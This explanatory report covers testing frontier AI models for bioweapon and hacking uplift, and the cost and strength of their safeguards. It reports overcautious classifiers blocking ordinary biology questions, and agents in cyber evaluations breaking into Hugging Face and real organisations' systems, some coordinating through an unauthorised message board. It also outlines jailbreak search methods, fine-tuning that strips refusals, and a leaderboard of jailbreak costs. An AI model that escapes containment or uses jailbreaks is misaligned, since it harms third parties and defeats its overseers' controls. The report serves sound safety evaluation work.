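It would be a mistake to read "no significant difference" as "no difference". A trial can only detect an effect if enough people succeed for the groups to differ by more than luck would explain. Statisticians usually aim for 80% *power*, an 80% chance that the trial will detect an effect if it really exists, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

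n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose that models really double the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.0660² ≈ 317,

or about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as the trial had. (Hong and colleagues tested only whether models help, not whether they hinder. A one-sided test like that needs about 250 per group.) The denominator is the square of the difference between the two rates, so a smaller effect requires a much larger trial.

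| If models really multiply success by | Success rate with models | People needed per group | Compared with the 77 in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 9.2% | about 1,640 | 21 times as many |
| 2 | 13.2% | about 320 | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 19.8% | about 100 | 1.3 times as many |

The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. Outside forecasters also overestimated how many would finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that subject experts and people with a strong forecasting record expected 12% and 27%. The work was much harder for beginners than almost anyone had thought, which is reassuring but also explains why the trial couldn't show much about the models.

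The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 640 people would cost about $8 million. The figure might be lower, because METR considers most of the costs fixed, but someone would still have to supervise four times as many beginners in a laboratory. An easier task would cost less, since more people would succeed and the groups could be smaller, but it would also be less like making a weapon. Measuring progress through small steps, as the researchers did, is probably the best compromise, because it provides some information about every participant instead of only the nine who finished.

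Even a clear result would not measure risk directly. The institute's forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful, this would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Laboratory work is one part of an attack, and the trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory.

### Why the models didn't help more

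One explanation is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better models may not make much difference.

However, the models also gave a lot of bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". For SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right pieces of DNA, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people in the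 group had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve completed the task, which is 41% of those 29 and about twice the success rate implied by the original count. Poor lab technique therefore explains fewer of the failures than that count suggested.

The 41% may be too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. But choosing the pieces requires only a computer, so a better model could keep people from choosing the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found and handle badly worded questions better. The team expects future trials to find more uplift.

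Mak and other SecureBio scientists have also argued that people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) write in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support. More than half of the participants without models managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But producing the virus was harder than the researchers had expected, so the trial doesn't show that the barrier is a myth.

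Models clearly help more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores existed. A developer that relied on this study would reach a much more alarming conclusion than one that relied on the laboratory trial, although the two studies used models from about the same period.

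### Results arrive after the models have changed

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026. According to METR, four frontier models launched during the trial. Participants could use GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. When OpenAI had to decide how dangerous Astra was in August 2026, the best laboratory evidence was about models from a year earlier.

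METR reports that the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, much of it spent designing tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting. A team that has already done this could work faster, but no company will hold back every model for eight weeks of laboratory sessions. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests are still reliable. A developer could then release a model based on quick tests and tighten its safeguards if the next trial turned out badly. This wouldn't work for an open model, because the developer can't take back the weights. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, also concludes that human trials are too expensive, slow and ethically constrained to replace automated tests.

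Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models yet. Before releasing its Beam model, the developer Reflection ran a small trial in which novices used either Beam or a competitor's model, Kimi K3, to plan on paper how to reconstruct a virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices. This is a bold conclusion, because the report also acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant, that one participant's score was an outlier, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Anthropic also ran a trial only on paper, in which biologists with PhDs wrote significantly better plans with its Mythos Preview model than with the internet alone, although no plan was fully workable.

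Help to experts may matter more than help to novices. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons concerns well-funded teams that design something new, and a trial of beginners following known methods provides little evidence about how much a model would help such teams. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, it isn't obvious how to score a design that nobody has made before, and the research itself could produce dangerous knowledge.

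### Attackers may get more out of a model than testers do

A model's performance depends heavily on how people use it. Getting its best performance, which is called elicitation, can involve rewording requests, giving it tools or training it further on the task. If attackers try harder than the testers did, the model will be more dangerous than the tests suggested.

On the virology test, novices using models scored 28%, while the latest models scored at least 55% with no human involved. Some of the gap may come from differences between models, but Zhang also found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. The novices must have asked poor questions, ignored good answers or led the model to change them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of sick cells might have helped the model diagnose the problem. Participants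 had only four hours of training in using AI, and an attacker with a year to prepare could become much more skilled. More use alone isn't enough, however, since the people who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Attackers can also try more often than testers do. Suppose a model finds a working way into a system in 5% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing only failures (0.95 to the tenth power), and might report that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. This matters most for hacking, where another attempt takes little time or money and the attacker can tell at once whether it worked. In biology, a failed attempt can use up weeks of work and materials, and the attacker may not know why it failed.

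Developers have some advantages over attackers. They can test a model without its safeguards, train it further and spend more on computing than most criminals could. But they have to finish testing before the release, while attackers can keep working for as long as the model is available and share what they learn. METR notes that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to allow for this but doesn't say by how much. Nobody has a good method for choosing the amount, as Anthropic discovered when it tried to keep a sixfold safety buffer.

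### When the test itself does harm

Good elicitation makes a test more dangerous to run. In biology, researchers can limit the danger by choosing a harmless virus and being careful about what they publish. Active Site's advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks before authorising publication. Hacking tests are harder to contain, because testers give an agent (a model that can act on a computer by itself) a goal and hacking tools, and then have to make sure it attacks only the practice target.

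Testers failed to contain their own evaluations several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) links to a report that about 700 of them had worked together through an unauthorised message board. Anthropic's models also reached the systems of real organisations during evaluations that had been set up incorrectly, and in August Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations. No customer misused a model in these cases, but the failures damaged other companies' security and led to a pause in the testing meant to reveal such dangers.

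On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for incidents of this kind. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices draw partly on CAISSI's experience of running its own secure tests. They cover significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break its operator's limits. If an attacker tricks an agent into doing something, for instance by hiding commands in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed, so the practices do not cover it.

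According to the National Law Review, the agencies recommend that an organisation assess the risk before a test begins, and that its leaders be satisfied with the result. It should run agents on single-use machines that can reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. It should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in this set-up. The monitoring has to be out of the agents' reach, and testers should place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent gets out.

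If an agent does get out, the testers should stop it automatically, pause similar agents and keep enough records to reconstruct what happened, including the model's weights where necessary. They should have people verify the main facts and cross-check them with models from a different family. They should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised. Before restarting, they should rebuild the environment from verified copies and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. The practices aren't binding, but The National Law Review expects them to become the benchmark for whether a developer has acted reasonably.

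All of this makes a hacking test slower and more expensive, and can also make it less realistic. Criminals can let an agent search the web, download tools and ask other models for help, while a well-contained agent can reach only what the testers have approved. Testers can copy useful websites and software into the range, but this takes staff time, and a real attacker would still have whatever they leave out.

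## Building safeguards at a cost that developers and users will bear

When tests can't rule out that a model would help an attacker, the developer needs safeguards before it releases the model. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, check requests and answers with classifiers, or limit who may use the most dangerous abilities. Developers usually combine these measures. The developer pays for the computing and staff time, but much of the burden falls on people with a good reason to ask about viruses or security flaws.

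### Filtering the training data

A model trained on no text about growing dangerous viruses can give an attacker less help. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data and training models from scratch on the rest. A keyword search that needed little computing picked out suspicious documents, and a classifier then selected which ones to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

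Filtering training data is cheap only if the developer chooses the right topics before training. If it later finds that it left too much in, the only thorough remedy is to retrain the model, which is extremely expensive for a frontier model. Filtering also affects every user equally. A vaccine researcher needs much of the same knowledge as a weapon-maker, and the developer can't give her access to it if the model never learned it.

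Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information included in a request, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. For hacking, it is hard to see what a developer would remove, because the code that teaches a model to write good software also helps it find flaws in software.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers also train their models on examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, and it stops people who ask directly and give up when refused. It is much weaker against *jailbreaks*, which word or disguise a request so that the model answers anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its training blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts.

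Newer models seem to resist jailbreaks better. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic used different attacks on a different subject, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the improvement since 2025 is real.

Trained refusals are part of the model, which makes it hard to exempt people who have a legitimate need. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two levels of access for approved security professionals, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the outer layer of checks from GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's training in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, the ordinary version completed 1.5% of advanced security requests, such as getting past a login system, and the version with Blue access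 completed 2.0%.

To get more of the requests completed, OpenAI had to train a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it offers through Red and which completed 95.0% of them. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting security flaws, partly because its reports were shorter and less detailed, according to OpenAI. A developer that relies on trained refusals may therefore have to train, test and maintain a second model for the people it wants to exempt.

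### How classifiers work

A classifier is separate from the model it protects, so the developer can change it or switch it off for some users without retraining the model. Anthropic has published more about the cost of its classifiers than other frontier developers have about theirs.

To build its first system, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then produced many example requests and answers for each category. Anthropic translated some of the examples into other languages and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers, and added harmless questions to the training data so that the classifiers would block fewer legitimate users.

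An early prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical. The improved version, which Anthropic described in February 2025, increased the computing needed to answer users by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That rise amounts to about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations Anthropic tested, too few to distinguish from chance.

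Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried to make the system use less computing and be harder to fool. They first replaced the two separate checks with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer alongside the request while the model is still writing. An answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless to a classifier that can't see that the user introduced the phrase as code for dangerous chemicals. The exchange classifier caught more of these tricks, but it used 50% more computing than the system it replaced.

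The team then stopped using an expensive classifier on everything. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one, which cost roughly three times as much to run. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of this arrangement is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

Together with better engineering and newer classifiers, this two-stage check made the system 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. The small classifier can have a low threshold for flagging, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

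In the final system, the first check adds almost no computation because a *probe* replaces the small classifier. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already calculates as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's open model Gemma 3. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word). Running a small separate model as a classifier takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

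### What a classifier costs a developer

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems. The first column of figures below gives each system's computing as a percentage of what the last-generation system used, so 3.5% means 3.5% of that system's computing, not of the computing used to run the model. The second gives the percentage of all users' queries that each system refused. The last column isn't from the paper. It assumes that a developer spends $1 billion a year on *inference*, the computing used to answer users, and that the last-generation system adds 23.7% to that bill, as Anthropic's first published system did.

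| System | Computing, relative to the last generation | Queries refused | Yearly cost on a $1 billion inference bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate checks on requests and answers) | 100% | 0.073% | $237 million |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | $356 million |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | $66 million |
| Final system (probe, then classifier) | 3.5% | 0.050% | $8 million |

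The $8 million is close to Anthropic's own estimate. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4.0. On the same bill, that would be about $10 million a year. The percentage would be higher for a smaller model, because the second classifier needs the same amount of computing whichever model it protects.

The headline figures make the improvement look somewhat larger than it is. The "40x" reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. Relative to the last-generation system, the reduction is about 29x. Anthropic also claims an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% for the 2025 system to 0.05%. But the last-generation system in the table refused only 0.073% of queries, so the drop from that system is about a third. The final system refused slightly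 more than the two before it, although it was also the hardest to break in Anthropic's own red-teaming.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, whose employees wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++* and measured the final system on one month of the company's private traffic. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but its reviewers could not check that traffic. The figures also cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer needs further rules and training data to cover hacking, and it has to pay the people who write the rules and those who test the system by attacking it.

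Even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be small next to the cost of running the model. Computing cost was a plausible reason to avoid classifiers in early 2025, when they increased it by nearly a quarter, but it is now a poor reason for a large developer with a closed model.

### The people behind an average refusal rate

A low average refusal rate is compatible with a high rate for a small group of users. Suppose that a classifier refuses 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, that one query in 1,000 comes from a professional biologist, and that all the refusals fall on biologists. The classifier would then refuse half of the biologists' queries and none from other users. Refusals are unlikely to be that concentrated in practice, but the average would be the same if they were.

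Refusals also disrupt long tasks more than single questions. If an agent makes 200 requests during a job, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of being refused, the chance of at least one refusal is about 10% (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰), and one can be enough to spoil the job.

The most visible false refusals of 2026 came from a much broader classifier. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it admitted that the model's safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". It had chosen to block almost all questions about biology. According to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026), users posted screenshots of basic questions that had set off the safeguards, including one about mitochondria and one about open problems in cancer research. Fable 5 usually hands a blocked question to Opus 5, a less capable model, so most users still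 get an answer. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users also had sessions stop in the middle of a task.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the decision to release Fable 5 with a crude biology classifier. The company had found in tests that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they couldn't get elsewhere. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, and the crude one allowed everyone outside biology to use the model in the meantime. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts, and it reports that the number of biology questions diverted to Opus 5 fell by about 85%.

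That is a large improvement for a patient trying to understand a blood test, but not for a toxicologist. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic concedes that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The classifier is following its rules when it blocks these questions. The company has decided to block a whole field of legitimate work because it can't reliably identify the few people who would misuse it. A measure that counts only the classifier's mistakes would leave out this burden.

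Security researchers have a similar problem, and many have met high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic began letting Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, look for security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* claims that users of its programming tool can expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the hacking safeguards. The model still diverts requests to write an *exploit* (code that uses a flaw to break in) or run a *penetration test* (an authorised attack on a network to check its defences).

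Safeguards can also interrupt work that has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. In a note on its test results, Anthropic says that Fable 5 scored zero on some tasks in a test of business workflows because the safeguards intervened. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 lost points in the same way on a test of general computer use. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks were affected. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks might pause or stop tasks with no obvious connection to hacking, especially during long agent runs.

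Developers have a commercial reason to reduce false refusals. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios for *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. But the same pressure could lead a company to loosen a safeguard too far, which outsiders would struggle to notice. The public evidence on false refusals consists mostly of complaints, which don't measure how often they happen, and percentage reductions from baselines that the companies haven't published. Refusal rates for each profession would be much more informative, and an outside tester could estimate them by asking every new model the same harmless professional questions.

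### Fuller access for vetted users

A classifier's only input is the text of a conversation, and a thief may ask for the same exploit as a bank's security team. A developer that wants to help only the security team therefore has to find out who is asking.

Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can buy access to Fable, but Anthropic restricts Mythos to people and organisations it has vetted through a cybersecurity programme or a life sciences programme. At the September launch, only some US organisations had Mythos 5.1. The life sciences programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants. Other biologists and chemists still had to use the weaker Opus models for their professional work, as Anthropic acknowledged in August when it announced cheaper subscriptions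 for scientists.

OpenAI divides Astra's abilities in a similar way. The version on general release will review code for security problems but won't create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the full hacking abilities first, and wider access is to follow through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure. It also reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't judge whether they were well chosen.

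Neither company has published what vetting costs. Checking applications is probably a small part of the cost. If a reviewer spent two hours on each of 10,000 applications, the work would keep about ten people busy for a year. But approved accounts are also attractive to thieves, because they give access to the model with fewer safeguards. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to log in with a physical security key. It also monitors what approved users do and requires them to make legal declarations about how they will use the model.

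The rules OpenAI published for applicants in June 2026 show the burden that vetting places on users. Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. They can test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they should keep this work in an account separate from their customer-facing products. Approval isn't automatic, and a company can't get access to the specialised model just by signing a contract.

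These rules exclude some people who would use the model well. A security software company can't build its vetted access into products for its customers, so a small hospital that buys one gets no benefit from the company's approval. Customers with vetted access must also negotiate separately for "zero data retention", under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. This may rule out organisations that have to keep their data confidential. Individuals can apply, but OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A student who looks for software flaws in her spare time will probably find that harder to show than a bank will.

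A company's commercial interests can also influence whom it approves. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to approve large customers quickly. Limiting access is still the best way to give professionals the abilities that classifiers block for everyone else. But it means that a private company, sometimes with one government, decides who counts as a legitimate scientist, and a researcher outside the United States may have no way to appeal.

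### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers, so they don't protect an open model. Anyone who downloads it can also undo much of its refusal training by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on their own examples. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers have struggled to make refusals last through more than a few dozen steps of such training.

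Objectives 5 and 6 of the first draft of NIST AI 800-1 recommended that developers be able to withdraw access, monitor use and moderate a model's behaviour after release. This is impossible for an open model, so the AI Alliance argued in its comment on the draft that the guidance was unfair to open models. It also pointed out that much of the value of such models comes from the absence of central control, which lets businesses adapt them freely and researchers look inside them for weaknesses that might stay hidden in a closed model.

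The AI Alliance wanted NIST to give each task to whoever is best placed to do it. The original developer would test the model, train it to behave safely and supply safety tools, and the companies that use the model would add protections to suit their products. Those companies know what they are building, and the same ability can be more dangerous in some products than in others. A model that summarises restaurant menus, for example, needs fewer protections than one that summarises terrorist threats. The AI Alliance also wanted NIST to judge open models by their marginal risk, and cited a July 2024 US government report that recommended against restricting open weights "at this time".

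This division of labour is sensible for accidents and for customers' misuse of a company's product. It does little about a person who downloads the model to misuse it, because that person is then responsible for adding the safeguards. The AI Alliance also recommends that developers collect reports of harmful answers and pay people who find weaknesses, but what developers learn this way can improve only the next version. The marginal risk argument is stronger, but it can't justify releasing the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold. The government report also called for monitoring and a capacity to respond to specific risks, so its advice could change as models improved.

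Filtering is the main exception, because its effect stays in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models protected by other methods could withstand. This weakens the claim that developers of open models can do nothing lasting about misuse. Smaller companies can also afford filtering.

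However, the models in the study had only 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models. The study doesn't show whether a more capable model could work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology. An attacker can also give a filtered model the scientific papers removed from its training data, or connect it to a search engine. If the model is open, no classifier will catch the resulting conversation. Filtering therefore protects much better against novices who wouldn't know which papers to look for than against a trained team, which could find the papers and might also have the skill to retrain the model.

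## Testing whether safeguards hold

After building a safeguard, a developer has to use red-teaming to find out how hard it is to defeat. Capability tests can't show this, because testers often run them with the safeguards switched off. Red-teamers, who may be people or programs, look above all for a *universal jailbreak*, one technique that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a whole field. A technique that works on only one question is much less useful, because someone with a long project would need a new one at every step.

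### Setting up a test

The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to give a red team a clear task, a measure of success and an incentive to succeed. As in an uplift trial, the task is a safe substitute for the real harm, and it should be at least as easy as causing that harm. If a team has to get ten detailed answers about making a nerve agent and gets only six, it has failed, but an attacker who already knows most of the chemistry may need only two.

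To test Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked them to find one technique that worked on all eight. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of what an unprotected model would say. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. The researchers called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

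An answer can pass a checklist like this and still be wrong, because a jailbreak can make a model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. The more recent *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this loss of competence disappears as models become more capable, so developers shouldn't count on it.

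Counting jailbreaks also gives a minor one the same weight as a disastrous one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a common scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from zero to three: how much ability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The first score matters most, and a jailbreak that helps someone knock a website offline gets a zero on it if the attacker could buy the same service on the black market. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

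A red team should resemble the attacker in skill, time and access, but it rarely does. A hostile state that assigned twenty people to the problem for a year would have about 40,000 hours of work, while five testers with two weeks have 400. The institute suggests offsetting such a gap by giving the team extra access to the model or splitting a hard task into parts. It also asks developers to tell the team at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn, and to consider waiving legal terms that would hinder testing.

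Testers have some advantages of their own. Anthropic gave its participants free access to the model, sample questions and the checklists used to grade answers. Criminals have no checklist, may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and can lose their accounts if the developer notices the misuse.

The team should attack the product that customers will use. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let harmful answers through even when the classifier worked. The institute also suggests testing the model without its safeguards, which helps a developer see how much protection each layer adds.

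### Who should attack the system

| Testers | What the developer pays for | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Salaries | Weaknesses that the designers and testers both overlooked |
| Hired specialists | Fees, and staff to support them | Attacks that need other skills or more time than the contract allows |
| The public, through a bounty | Rewards, and staff to check claims | Attacks by people who want guaranteed pay or prefer to keep a technique secret |
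| Government testers | Mostly staff time | Anything they can't try in the time and with the access the developer gives them |
| An automated search | Computing and use of the model | Techniques that nobody put into the search |

Internal teams can test every version from the start of development, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. The institute therefore lists independence and freedom from conflicting incentives among the qualities to look for when assembling a team. A company that relies on its own automated tests may also tune its safeguards to those tests, which is one reason Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular testing by people.

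A bounty is a cheap way to get many people to attack a system. Anthropic offered up to $35,000, depending on how many of eight questions an attack answered and in how much detail. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking its final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. If Anthropic had paid the full $35,000 for that vulnerability and nothing to anyone else, it would have paid about $20 per hour of work. Hiring specialists for the same number of hours, at an assumed $150 an hour, would have cost about $260,000.

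The low price of bounties can deter experts, since someone who can earn $150 an hour elsewhere has little reason to spend weeks on work that will probably pay nothing. Some people also seem to join for the free access to a model, so Anthropic's count of attempts included only people whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. Anthropic also raised its rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut them for narrower ones. This is sensible if universal jailbreaks are the main danger, but it gives people less reason to report a weakness that affects only one or two questions.

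People who find a jailbreak outside such a programme may have nowhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies what they find, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a Californian nonprofit that looks for such weaknesses, so he has an interest in better terms for researchers. But the problem also affects developers, because unreported jailbreaks can go unfixed.

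Specialists and governments have skills that a bounty may not attract. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes testing GPT-5 with OpenAI, which led to fixes. The UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI have all attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge about weapons, though secrecy may keep them from publishing what they find.

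### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models

Developers usually test their own safeguards with their own methods, so outsiders can't compare the results. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from four companies. They started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which an attacker can combine in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, spread evenly across the main types of attack, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

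The researchers tried these attacks on harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Each field had 72 requests, half of them detailed technical questions and the other half more general requests with an obviously harmful purpose. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it succeeded on fewer than four. In the remaining fields, the attack had to succeed on half of 24 new requests and then on at least 75% of all 72. An attack that passed the final stage in any field counted as a universal jailbreak.

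| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

The safeguards on two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also held. When the researchers repeated each of the 180 technical requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 for none.

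The dollar figures are useful for ranking the models, but they don't show what a criminal would pay. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is what the researchers spent on random attacks divided by the number of jailbreaks they found, and it applies only to an attacker who already has their software. Their more careful estimate, which allows for near-duplicate jailbreaks and the cost of checking that an attack is reliable, is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These amounts are still too low to deter anyone. They exclude biology, where random search found no jailbreaks for either model.

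The $14,000 figure, by contrast, is a statistical bound that depends on how many attacks the researchers tried. If they had tried ten times as many and still found nothing, the bound would have been ten times as high, even with the same safeguards.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It says $58 is enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested", but $58 buys a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. Neither the random nor the expert attacks produced a universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

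Biology may have been different because of how the companies protect it. When the researchers sent harmful biology requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's service blocked nearly all of them before the model began to answer, and Grok's blocked more than 80%. Both services blocked few or no requests in the other fields, except that Grok's blocked 39% of the chemical requests. This suggests that an extra layer of checks makes a difference and that both companies could extend theirs to other fields.

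The grading may also explain part of the result. An answer counted as harmful only if three automated graders agreed, and a manual check of 600 answers found that this system had missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% in biology. If the misses were spread evenly across jailbreaks, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the researchers found universal jailbreaks for explosives, where the graders missed 27% of successes, and ten for biology on the older Grok 4.3. But they may well have overlooked some biology jailbreaks on the newer models.

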